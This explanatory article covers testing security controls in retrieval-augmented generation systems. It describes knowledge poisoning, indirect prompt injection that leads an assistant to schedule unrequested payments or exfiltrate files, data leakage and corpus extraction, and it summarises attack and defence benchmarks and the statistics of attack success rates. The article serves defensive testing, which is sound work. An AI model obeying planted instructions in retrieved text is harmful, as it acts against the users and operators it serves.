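# Residual risk in retrieval-augmented generation: testing whether layered security controls work

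## What can go wrong in a RAG system, and what is residual risk?

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system fetches documents relevant to a query and gives them to a language model as the basis of its answer. This lets the model use material newer or more private than its training data. Researchers introduced the method in 2020, and many companies now use it to answer questions about their policies, manuals and contracts. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) cites an industry survey that put enterprise adoption at 51% in 2024, up from 31% the year before.

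The same design creates a security problem. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker who can change what the system reads can change what it answers, without touching the model or the user's question. Operators respond with controls, which are measures meant to lower the chance or the harm of an attack. They usually install several at different stages of the system, so that an attack should have to pass all of them. Residual risk is the risk that remains with these layered controls in place, given how well they actually work.

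### One query through the pipeline

Suppose a clerk at a building firm asks the company's assistant, "What are our payment terms with Norland Timber, and can you schedule their latest invoice?" Much of what decides the answer happened before she typed the question. During ingestion, the system collected contracts, emails and supplier web pages, which make up its corpus. Software split each document into passages, because a whole contract covers too many subjects to match one short question well. An embedding model then converted each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The passages and their vectors form the index, which the system searches at query time.

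When the question arrives, the embedding model converts it into a vector too, and a component called the retriever picks the passages whose vectors lie nearest. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write this step as

R(q, D) = Top_k { σ(E(q), E(D_i)) }, for i = 1, …, N

Here D is a corpus of N documents, q is the query, E is the embedding model and σ is a measure of similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The retriever keeps the k documents with the highest scores. The score measures only how similar a document is to the query, and does not account for whether the document is true, who wrote it or whether the clerk has a right to read it.

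Some systems reorder the candidates with a second model. The system then assembles the context, which means that it places the chosen passages in the prompt next to the operator's standing instructions and the clerk's question. The model generates the answer y from all of this:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

where F is the model and P the instructions. Everything reaches the model as text, and a model has no sure way to tell a sentence that the operator wrote from one that a stranger put in a document. Finally the assistant shows the clerk the payment terms and, if it has access to the accounting software, schedules the invoice.

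*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) marks two trust boundaries on this path. Outside documents cross the first when they enter the system, where they can persist in storage, and retrieved passages cross the second when they enter the prompt. Attackers have no direct access to the splitting and indexing steps between these boundaries, but those steps process a malicious document like any other.

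### The main threats

Knowledge poisoning means placing false documents in the corpus so that the system gives the attacker's answer. For example, someone with write access to the firm's shared drive uploads a notice with a wrong bank account for Norland Timber. When the clerk later asks where to send the money, the retriever finds the notice and the model repeats the wrong account details, without any component malfunctioning. The notice stays in the index until somebody removes it, so it can mislead every later user who asks a similar question.

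In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the system will retrieve, and the model follows them instead of the user's. For example, an invoice might contain text that leads the assistant to schedule a payment nobody requested. The damage depends heavily on what the assistant can do. An assistant without access to the accounting software could only give a strange or misleading answer.

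A RAG system can leak documents to the wrong reader without an attacker. Suppose the account that ingested the firm's files could read everything, including a board paper on redundancies. A junior employee asks about next year's staffing, and the assistant answers from the board paper. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a component with broad permissions that acts for a person with narrow ones. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration on Microsoft Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, in which a RAG workflow exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

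An attacker can extract the corpus through ordinary queries, by asking many questions and piecing the documents together from the answers. A competitor might use a publisher's help assistant this way to recover most of a paid manual. In membership inference, the attacker wants only to learn whether a particular document, such as a patient's record, is in the corpus.

Xu and colleagues also keep a separate class for manipulation of the retrieval step, for instance through a tampered embedding model, but only 5 of the 64 attack papers in their survey fall into it. They sort the harms by the classical security properties. Poisoning and injection damage the integrity of answers, and either can also reduce availability by making the system refuse legitimate questions. Leakage and extraction breach confidentiality.

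Each of these examples assumes a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they know, what they can change and what they want. How hard an attack is can depend on the threat model. Ward and Harguess contrast an outsider, who must first discover the system and find a way to submit a document, with an employee who already has upload rights and skips those steps. Some attackers target the answer to one exact question, while others try to shift the answers on a whole topic. Checking answers one at a time can miss an attack on a topic, because the effect shows only across many queries.

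### Where the usual controls act

The table shows where the common controls apply as the system processes the clerk's query. These positions are approximate because operators often run the same kind of check at more than one point.

| Stage | Control | What it does | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Source vetting | Admits documents from approved sources only and records their origin | Poisoning, injection |
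| Ingestion, answer | Redaction | Removes personal or secret details from documents or answers | Leakage, extraction |
| Retrieval | Access rules | Restrict the search to documents that the person asking may read | Leakage |
| Retrieval | Retrieval filters | Drop passages that look abnormal or lack support from other passages | Poisoning |
| Context | Injection classifiers | Flag passages that contain instructions to the model | Injection |
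| Answer | Output checks | Compare the answer with its sources and block protected content | Poisoning, leakage, extraction |
| Action | Limits on actions | Restrict the available tools and require human approval for costly steps | Injection, poisoning |
| All stages | Monitoring | Logs queries, passages and answers and raises alerts on unusual patterns | Extraction, and failures of other controls |

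Source vetting and access rules prevent events. Monitoring detects events that still occur, but it reduces harm only if somebody acts on the alert in time. Operators also need a way to correct the damage, such as tracing a false answer to the passage that caused it and removing that passage from the index.

Research is spread unevenly across the entries in the table. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers start with the integrity of the corpus, but only four of the 56 defence papers do. An imbalance this large makes gaps in coverage likely.

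### Inherent risk, residual risk and the factors of risk

Many security teams use definitions published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its guide *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition of risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". Inherent risk is the risk an organisation faces when management has taken no direct action to alter its severity. Residual risk is what remains after the organisation has documented and carried out its responses.

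NIST's glossary entry for *residual risk* also lists narrower definitions, under which it is the portion of risk left after security measures or countermeasures. The difference matters in practice because a firm's responses can include insurance, which changes who pays for a successful attack but not how likely the attack is. The narrower sense is the useful one for testing a RAG system.

Quinn and colleagues calculate exposure to a risk as the total loss if the event occurs, multiplied by the probability that it occurs. When they describe mitigation, they mention measures that make a threat event less likely to materialise, measures that make it less likely to succeed, and measures that limit the damage. Dividing the probability along those lines gives a formula that suits testing better:

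risk per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

In an example with invented figures, 40 invoices with hidden instructions enter the building firm's corpus in a year. Each counts as an attempt, a quarter of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $20,000. The firm considers three controls: accepting invoices only from registered suppliers, adding an injection classifier, and requiring a manager's approval for payments above a small sum.

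| Controls in place | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (inherent risk) | 40 | 0.25 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Registered suppliers only | 10 | 0.25 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Injection classifier | 40 | 0.05 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Manager's approval | 40 | 0.25 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| All three (residual risk) | 10 | 0.05 | $4,000 | $2,000 |

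Each control changes a different factor, and because the factors multiply, the combination looks far better than any single control. The last row may understate the risk, however, because it assumes that the classifier works as well behind the supplier rule as it does alone. If the rule blocks mainly clumsy attempts, the ten that remain will be the skilled ones. If 15% of those succeed instead of 5%, the residual risk is $6,000, three times the figure in the table, even though the controls have not changed.

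Most published security tests report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's stated goal. The ASR estimates only the middle factor in the formula. If the firm halves the ASR by improving its classifier but also lets the assistant pay invoices ten times larger, the expected loss rises fivefold even though the test result has improved. An assistant that reads the open web may also face thousands of attempts for every one that reaches an internal archive, so a 5% ASR that is tolerable for the archive could be ruinous on the web.

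Even as an estimate of the middle factor, an ASR holds only for the threat model tested. Xu and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded 97% of the time on a standard question set with five planted passages per question. The attacker knew the target question and could already write to the corpus. The figure therefore applies only to attackers who are past the first trust boundary, and it doesn't measure how often attackers get that far. An operator who multiplies it by the number of suspicious emails the firm receives, including those that never enter the index, will overstate the risk. For similar reasons, Xu and colleagues warn against ranking headline results from different studies, which vary in the attacker's access, the number of documents the attacker may plant and what counts as success.

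### Three claims about a control

People often say that a control "works" when their evidence supports only a weaker claim. In the assessment step of NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". For a RAG system, it helps to separate the claims that a control exists, that it operates as configured and that it lowers risk, because each needs its own evidence.

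Suppose the building firm has bought its injection classifier. An architecture diagram and a licence are enough to show that the control exists. Logs can show that it operates as configured, scanning every message it should and blocking those that score above the threshold. But if the configuration covers what the clerk types and not the documents that the retriever fetches, a classifier that operates exactly as configured will do nothing about instructions hidden in invoices. Even with the right configuration, it might block only attempts that the model would have ignored anyway, which would raise the block count without reducing the risk. It might also create a new risk if it stops so many genuine invoices that the clerks start to work around the assistant.

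Official definitions have not always distinguished between implementing a control as planned and reducing risk. NIST's *control effectiveness* glossary entry defines the term as a measure of whether a control contributes to reducing security or privacy risk. A separate entry, NIST's *Security Control Effectiveness*, takes its wording from a guide to continuous monitoring. It covers how consistently the implementation complies with the security plan and how well that plan meets the organisation's needs given its tolerance for risk. Under this second definition, a faithfully implemented control can appear effective even if nobody has measured its effect on attacks. A claim about residual risk requires the first definition, which is stricter because it depends on risk reduction.

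A risk assessment can also produce a lower score without any such measurement. Ward and Harguess scored the likelihood and impact of attacks on a generic company RAG system, multiplied the two, and then repeated the scoring with a list of controls in place. The score for poisoning fell from 19.88 to 6.94 because they lowered the likelihood from 6.63 to 4.63 and the impact from 3 to 1.5. The score for disclosure of sensitive information fell from 19.5 to 10.41. They based the second set of scores on reasoning about how each control would limit an attacker, and they report no attacks on a system with the controls switched on and off. The lower scores are therefore informed expectations, and Ward and Harguess call for red-team exercises, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would, to verify them.

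## How do you test whether a single control works?

Ward and Harguess lowered their risk scores because they expected the controls to limit an attacker. To find out whether a control does so, a tester attacks the same system with the control off and then on, and compares the results. The comparison is informative only if nothing else changes between runs and the attack can succeed without the control.

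### Stating a claim that can fail

No test result could contradict the claim that a filter "protects against poisoning". A testable claim names the attacker, the attacker's budget, the outcome, the expected change and the cost to ordinary use. For the building firm's assistant, it might read as follows:

> An outsider who can place up to three documents in the supplier folder and does not know about the retrieval filter makes the assistant state a false bank account in 30% of attempts. The filter lowers this to 10% or less and reduces the assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than two percentage points.

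The firm should write this down before the test, so that nobody can move the threshold to fit the result.

The number of texts an attacker plants can by itself decide whether the attack succeeds. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted five false texts per question in a system that retrieved five passages, so the false texts could fill the whole context. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that this attack works only when the false texts outnumber the correct ones among the retrieved passages. A filter that stops a single planted text of this kind may therefore have stopped an attack that would have failed anyway. A claim that the filter works should also include what the attacker knew about it, because someone who knows how it works may find a way around it.

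### The baseline and the positive control

The baseline is the attack success rate without the control. The tester has to measure it rather than take it from a published paper, using the same questions, retriever, model version, settings and copy of the corpus as the run with the control on.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran PoisonedRAG with its original code on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, and measured an ASR of 62% instead of the published 97%. The original model was no longer available, so they used GPT-4o-mini to write the false texts and answer the questions. When the stronger GPT-4.1 wrote the texts, the ASR rose to 84%. The retriever selected the false texts about equally often in both cases, so the difference arose when the model read them. An operator who measured 62% with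 a control on and compared it with the published 97% would wrongly credit the control with a 35-point reduction.

The test corpus matters even more. When Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts for each target question, PoisonedRAG's attack success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and with 30 texts it fell to 3%. They wrote these texts to match the target questions closely, which an operator who doesn't know the attacker's questions could not do. Still, the result shows that a test corpus with unusually many good documents can make any control look effective.

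A positive control checks that the attack succeeds when the control under test is switched off. The benchmark includes an attack called Phantom, which tries to make the system refuse questions that contain a certain phrase. With no defence on, Phantom succeeded 0% of the time on Natural Questions when the retriever compared vectors by the angle between them, and 97% of the time when it used the dot product instead. Under the first measure, Phantom also succeeded 0% of the time against three of the seven defences. Those zeros are not evidence that the defences work, because the attack had already failed without them.

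The opposite error is to count the system's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues discarded every question for which the system gave the attacker's answer even with nothing planted.

### Measuring every stage

An attack through a document has to pass several stages, and its overall chance is a product of conditional rates:

P(success) = P(enters the index) × P(reaches the model, if indexed) × P(changes the behaviour, if it reaches the model) × P(causes harm, if the behaviour changes)

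In the third stage, the model either treats a false statement as true or follows a planted instruction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker makes 1,000 attempts to get a notice with a false bank account to the building firm's clerks, and the four rates are 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.25.

| Condition | Enter the index | Reach the model | Change the answer | Cause a payment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
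| No filter | 500 | 400 | 240 | 60 | 6% |
| Filter halves the retrieval rate | 500 | 200 | 120 | 30 | 3% |
| Same filter, but the most convincing notices get through | 500 | 200 | 180 | 45 | 4.5% |

Halving any one of the four rates halves the total, as long as the other three stay the same. That condition fails in the last row because the attempts that get past the filter are the skilled ones, as with the supplier rule. The model therefore treats 90% of the remaining notices as true instead of 60%, and the filter achieves only half the expected reduction. A tester who measured only retrieval would have reported the filter as equally good in both rows.

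It also matters whether the tester counts documents or attempts, because a control can halve the share of planted documents that reach the model but hardly change the share of attempts in which at least one does. If an attacker plants five notices per attempt and the retriever selects each independently with a probability of 0.8, at least one almost always reaches the model. If a control halves that probability to 0.4, the chance that at least one gets through is still 92% (1 − 0.6⁵).

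Counts at each stage also show where an attack failed. Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with several simpler attacks. In one, the retriever selected all of the attack's texts, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. In another, the retriever selected none of the texts, and the model gave the attacker's answer 2% of the time. The success rates are almost the same, but the first attack failed at the model and the second at the retriever.

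The tester gives each planted document an identifier and logs whether it entered the index, what rank the retriever gave it, what the model answered, and what the user or connected software did next. The last stage is the hardest to observe. Testers often stop at the answer, so their attack success rate doesn't measure whether anyone would have acted on it.

Ablation means removing one component at a time to see how much each contributes. It guards against crediting a control for the effect of something else in the pipeline, such as a model that would have ignored the planted text anyway. But if two controls stop the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, and both appear useless. The tester should therefore also run the system with only one control enabled at a time.

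### The cost on harmless traffic

A filter that blocks every document has an ASR of zero. For this reason the experiment needs runs without an attack, which makes four in all:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Control off** | Normal answer quality | Baseline and positive control |
| **Control on** | False positives and lost quality | Remaining attack success |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the control flags as malicious. Even a low rate can be a problem, because harmless documents vastly outnumber malicious ones. If a corpus holds 100,000 harmless documents and ten malicious ones, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% removes 1,000 harmless documents to catch at most ten malicious ones.

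The tester should use real user questions where possible and compare how many the system answers correctly with the control on and off. The tester should also compare refusals, delays and the cost of extra model calls.

### What counts as success for each threat

For knowledge poisoning, the tester picks questions with known answers, chooses a false answer for each and plants documents that support it. The attack succeeds if the system gives the false answer. In a denial-of-service variant, it succeeds if the system refuses a question that it could otherwise answer. Testers learn more if they record correct answers, the attacker's answers and all other answers separately. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the RobustRAG defence cut the attack success rate of PoisonedRAG from 62% to 31%, but correct answers rose only from 27% to 43%. The remaining 26% were neither correct nor what the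 attacker wanted, which is better for security but of little help to the user.

A test for indirect prompt injection needs a user's task and an unrelated planted instruction. The instruction should request something harmless and easy to detect, such as a call to a dummy tool in an isolated copy of the system. The attack succeeds if the assistant attempts the call. The tool's log is better evidence than the text of the answer, which may mention an instruction the assistant ignored or omit one it obeyed. The tester also records whether the assistant finished the user's task. The harmless traffic for this test should include genuine documents that contain instructions, such as a manual that tells staff to send a form to the accounts department. An injection classifier may block many of these if the only harmless documents it has seen contained no instructions.

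To test for leakage, the tester can plant canary documents (harmless documents with a unique marker) and restrict each to certain test accounts. The tester then uses an account without permission to ask questions that the canary would answer. The attack succeeds if any protected content reaches that account, even paraphrased, so searching for the exact marker is not enough. The tester should also check whether the canary entered the model's context. If it did, the access rules failed, even if the model did not repeat the content. As a positive control, the tester asks the same questions from an account with permission, which should receive the content.

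An extraction test measures the share of the corpus that an attacker recovers within a fixed number of queries. A membership inference test checks whether the attacker can guess better than chance which documents in a mixed set are in the corpus. Tran and colleagues describe research showing that an answer's similarity to a document doesn't directly reveal membership, because the model may produce a similar answer from general knowledge. The researchers therefore compared the answer with that of a reference RAG system.

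### The early tests of single defences

Zou and colleagues (preprint 2024; USENIX Security 2025) tested four defences on 100 target questions from each of three question sets. They did not adapt the attack to any of the defences.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. A perplexity filter flags text with a high score, on the assumption that malicious text reads unnaturally. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to catch most false texts would also flag a large share of the genuine ones. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious text gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. An AUC of 0.25 means the malicious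 text looked more natural than the genuine text in about three of four pairs. A language model had written the malicious text fluently, while the genuine texts came from Wikipedia and the web. Reversing the filter would improve the score, but it would then discard the best-written documents.

Paraphrasing rewords the user's question before retrieval, so that documents written to match the original wording no longer match. It lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only slightly, from 90–99% to 79–93%. When the attacker had no access to the retriever, paraphrasing reduced the share of planted texts retrieved on MS-MARCO from 89% to 70%, and the ASR from 91% to 79%. The defence disrupted retrieval, but enough false texts still reached the model to mislead it.

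Removing duplicate documents changed nothing at all. The filter deleted only exact copies, and the attack produced a different text each time.

The last defence was to retrieve more passages, so that genuine ones would outnumber the five false ones. With 50 passages, only about 10% of the context was false, but the attack succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Planting more false texts raised the rate again. These results come from older models such as PaLM 2, so the exact rates are a poor guide to a current system. The failures of the defences' assumptions are more likely to carry over, because none of them depended on a weakness specific to PaLM 2.

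### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because it tested all the defences against the same attacks on the same system. The table shows the ASR on Natural Questions for four of the 13 attacks. The fourth, JamOracle, is designed to make the system refuse to answer.

| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG-AK | JamOracle |
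|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 94% | 88% | 87% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question | 62% | 93% | 83% | 97% |
| Perplexity filter | Drops unnatural text | 60% | 94% | 89% | 88% |
| Norm filter | Drops passages with unusually long vectors | 61% | 94% | 89% | 87% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to judge the passages and justify its answer | 57% | 41% | 62% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | Merges the passages with the model's own knowledge | 58% | 42% | 69% | 1% |
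| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines the answers | 31% | 28% | 26% | 11% |
| TrustRAG | Filters groups of similar passages, then consults the model's own knowledge | 5% | 3% | 4% | 1% |

The two detection filters had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the corpus, which makes it hard to find a threshold that separates poisoned text from genuine text. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG nearly eliminated the refusals but still let more than half of the PoisonedRAG attempts succeed. An operator who tested either one only against refusal attacks would badly overestimate its protection. Paraphrasing made JamOracle more successful, which is a reason to check for increases in the ASR as well as reductions.

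TrustRAG has by far the best results in the table, but Zhang and colleagues report that its accuracy was often more than 20% below that of an undefended system without an attack. They found in its logs that the first filter often removed all the retrieved passages, even when every one was genuine. The size of the loss due to TrustRAG itself is uncertain, because they appear to have measured its accuracy under attack, so the difference includes harm from both the attack and the defence. Running TrustRAG on harmless traffic would separate the two.

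The three defences that draw on the model's own knowledge would probably lose more accuracy on a private corpus than on Natural Questions, and might also be worse at recognising false documents. Natural Questions consists of public facts, many of which a model has learned in training, so the model can often answer correctly after rejecting every passage. It could not do this for a question about the building firm's payment terms with Norland Timber, which no model has learned.

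### The RAGuard ablation

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, published an ablation of a two-part defence in July 2026. The first part trains the retriever on examples of false documents so that it ranks them lower. The second is a check at inference time, when the system is answering a question. The model answers once with all five retrieved passages and then once more for each passage with that passage left out. The check gives passage i the score

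A_i = (1 − s_i) + λ · max(0, ΔH_i)

Here s_i is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without the passage, ΔH_i is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed, and λ is a weight set to 0.5. The system discards the passage with the highest score and then writes the final answer. The results below are for Natural Questions with 10% of the material poisoned.

| Configuration | ASR | Correct document among the top five |
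|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 10.1% | 25.9% |
| Retriever training only | 7.2% | 31.9% |
| Inference-time check only | 0% | 25.9% |
| Both parts | 0% | 31.4% |

According to the ablation, the inference-time check was entirely responsible for eliminating the measured attacks. The evidence that retriever training adds security is very weak. Kumar and colleagues calculated the attack success rate only over the 69 questions for which the retrieved candidates included a false document, so the fall from 10.1% to 7.2% is a drop from about seven successful attacks to five. At the other three poisoning levels they tested, the trained retriever had a higher attack success rate than the untrained one. The training did make the retriever better at finding correct documents.

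The zeros also need checking. Kumar and colleagues report that the check eliminated attacks in every configuration they defended, but one of these used keyword search at 10% poisoning, where the ASR was already zero without a defence, so it fails the positive control. They state that they ran each condition once, tested the check only at 10% and 30% poisoning, and did not test it against PoisonedRAG. They also write that a measured zero is "not a guarantee". The check is known to be weak against several false documents that agree with one another, because leaving out any one of them hardly changes the answer. PoisonedRAG plants five such documents per question.

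The check's effect on ordinary use also remains unclear, because the published results do not include a run on a corpus without poison. With five passages, the check requires six model calls before the final answer. At 30% poisoning, it lowered the share of questions with the correct document among the top five from 31.8% to 27.4% for the trained retriever. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it can discard a genuine passage that contains a unique fact. This could happen often in a company assistant, since removing the only contract that states a supplier's payment terms would change the answer.

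### What automated scanners cover and miss

Automated scanners such as garak, a well-known open-source tool maintained by NVIDIA, reduce the work of testing. Garak sends a large collection of prepared attack prompts to a model or an application and uses automatic detectors to flag replies that show a failure. The prompts cover many kinds of problem, including attempts to override the operator's instructions and to make the model reveal data. A scan is easy to repeat, so an operator can run one after each update to check whether a known weakness has returned.

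Most of these prompts enter through the user's question, whereas poisoning and indirect injection enter through the corpus. Some scanner tests place an instruction inside a document-like text, but they usually pass this text straight to the model. They test whether the model follows the instruction, but not whether the document would have entered the index or whether the retriever would have selected it. The operator also has to supply the test cases that depend on its own data, such as which bank account is the right one for Norland Timber or which employees may read the board paper, because a general scanner doesn't have this information.

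The scanner's prompts are fixed in advance, so a good result is only weak evidence that the control would stop an attacker who adapts to it. The detectors also make mistakes, and a scan doesn't normally measure how a control affects harmless traffic. An operator can use a scanner within the four-run design by scanning the system with the control off and then with it on. If the first scan finds no failures, a clean second scan is no evidence that the control works.

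## How many trials does a claim of low attack success need?

If an attack works with a control off and fails with it on, that is evidence that the control works, and more attempts make the evidence stronger. Suppose the building firm switches on its injection classifier and makes 50 attempts with planted invoices, and none succeeds. The observed attack success rate (ASR) is zero, but the true rate, the share that would succeed over an endless series of such attempts, may be higher. Even if the true rate were 2%, there would be a 36% chance that all 50 attempts fail (0.98⁵⁰).

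### The upper bound after a clean test

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

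| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | Shortcut 3/n | Laplace's estimate 1/(n + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 8.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 1.9% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% | 0.20% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

A claim that the ASR is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 attack attempts, all unsuccessful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight widely used safety test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items. If a model's true failure rate is 0.1%, a suite of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding no failures. In the RAGuard ablation, Kumar and colleagues measured an ASR of zero over 69 questions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.2%.

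The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests, not the probability that this control's true rate is below the bound. That probability would also depend on what the firm believed before the test. The firm also has to fix the number of attempts in advance. If it restarts the count after every successful attack and reports the first run of 50 attempts without one, the bound no longer holds.

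When some attempts succeed, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which extends the same reasoning to any number of successes. Suppose the firm wants to show that its retrieval filter keeps the ASR at 10% or less. Two successes in 50 attempts give an observed rate of 4% but an upper bound of 12.1%, so the test doesn't support the claim. Four successes in 100 attempts give the same observed rate, but the upper bound falls to 8.9%, which supports the claim.

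Showing that one version of a system is safer than another can take far more attempts than putting an upper bound on the attack success rate of a single version. Kaur calculates that 299 attempts with no successful attack are enough to set that bound at 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 attempts on each version.

### Laplace's estimate

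In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate the chance that the next trial succeeds, after s successes in n trials:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 50 attempts with no successes, Laplace's estimate is 1/52, or about 1.9%. The observed rate of 0% describes only the attempts already made, 1.9% is an estimate for the next attempt, and the upper bound of 5.8% is the highest true rate still plausible after the test. An operator claiming that the ASR is below a threshold should use the upper bound. Laplace's estimate is better for calculating an average, such as an expected loss.

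Laplace's formula assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the test, so it gives 50% when there is no data. After a short test, this assumption has a large effect on the estimate. If the operator has good evidence that the attack rarely works, the formula's estimate of 8.3% after ten failed attempts is probably too high. After thousands of attempts, the assumption affects the estimate much less in absolute terms, but it can still change it severalfold if the attack very rarely succeeds.

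### What happens when the attacker tries again

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts. In a RAG system, the attacker may not have to do anything more after planting a document, because every relevant question is another attempt.

Combining this formula with the upper bound shows how little assurance a clean test gives against a persistent attacker. After n clean attempts, the chance that at least one of the next k attempts succeeds could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(k/n). For the firm with 500 clean attempts, that is 45% over the next 100 attempts and 95% over the next 500. These are worst cases, but the test alone can't rule them out.

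Real attempts are rarely independent, however, and an experiment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, shows how much this matters. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports tests of indirect prompt injection against an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces. Across five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

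If each of the 25 attempts had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. The rate stayed well below 100% because the chance of success varied widely between cases. Some attacks worked often, but others failed almost every time, and repeating an attack does little when its chance of success is close to zero.

Two systems with the same average ASR can differ in how well they withstand repeated attacks. Suppose two systems each have an ASR of 10% on 100 questions. In the first, every attempt on every question has a 10% chance of success. In the second, the attack always works on ten questions and never on the other 90. After ten attempts per question, the expected share of questions with at least one successful attack is 65% for the first system and still 10% for the second. To tell the two apart, the tester has to repeat attempts on each question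 and record the results by question.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how to predict the effect of many jailbreak attempts, which try to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, from a smaller test. Their data covered 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two automated scorers. They made 100 attempts per request and predicted the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed.

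A simple prediction applies the repetition formula to each request's observed rate. It missed the measured result by 12 percentage points on average, because it assigns a zero chance of success to any request with no successes in 100 attempts. Feng and colleagues instead modelled the chances across all requests as a beta distribution, a flexible curve over values from 0 to 1, which allows small but non-zero chances. This reduced the average error to 1.7 points. In one case the measured result was 93%, while the simple method predicted 77% and their method predicted 89%.

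The number of attempts can change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly varied the text of the request was less successful than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but more successful by the 15th. A defender who ranks threats by single-attempt ASR could spend effort on the wrong one. A low ASR is also less reassuring when many people are attacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

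### What counts as one trial

Suppose the firm's 500 clean attempts consist of ten planted notices, each tested with 50 questions. If a notice fails with one question because the notice is clumsily worded, it will probably fail with the other 49 too. The test then provides much less information than 500 independent attempts would. The same happens when testers generate hundreds of attacks from a few templates or repeat the same question.

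Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. For the firm's ten groups of 50, a modest correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 5.9, which reduces the effective sample size from 500 to about 85 and raises the upper bound from 0.6% to roughly 3.5%. With a correlation of 1, the effective sample size is only ten and the bound is 26%. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in the formula for the bound is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

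The firm can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, because all the results are the same. The clustered standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) have a similar limitation. They count a group of fully correlated results as one observation, which works well when some attempts succeed and others fail, but the standard error is zero if every attempt fails. The firm could instead estimate the correlation from its baseline run with the control off, although it may differ with the control on.

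The tester should state the unit of sampling because it determines which attacks the result covers. A thousand attempts with one document give an accurate success rate for that document but almost no information about others. To learn how the system handles new documents or new questions, the tester needs to sample many of them. When a human expert adjusts each attempt in response to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 attempts.

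Published results are often unclear about the unit they count. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which found harmful responses for four of 328 prompts (1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%). Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience.

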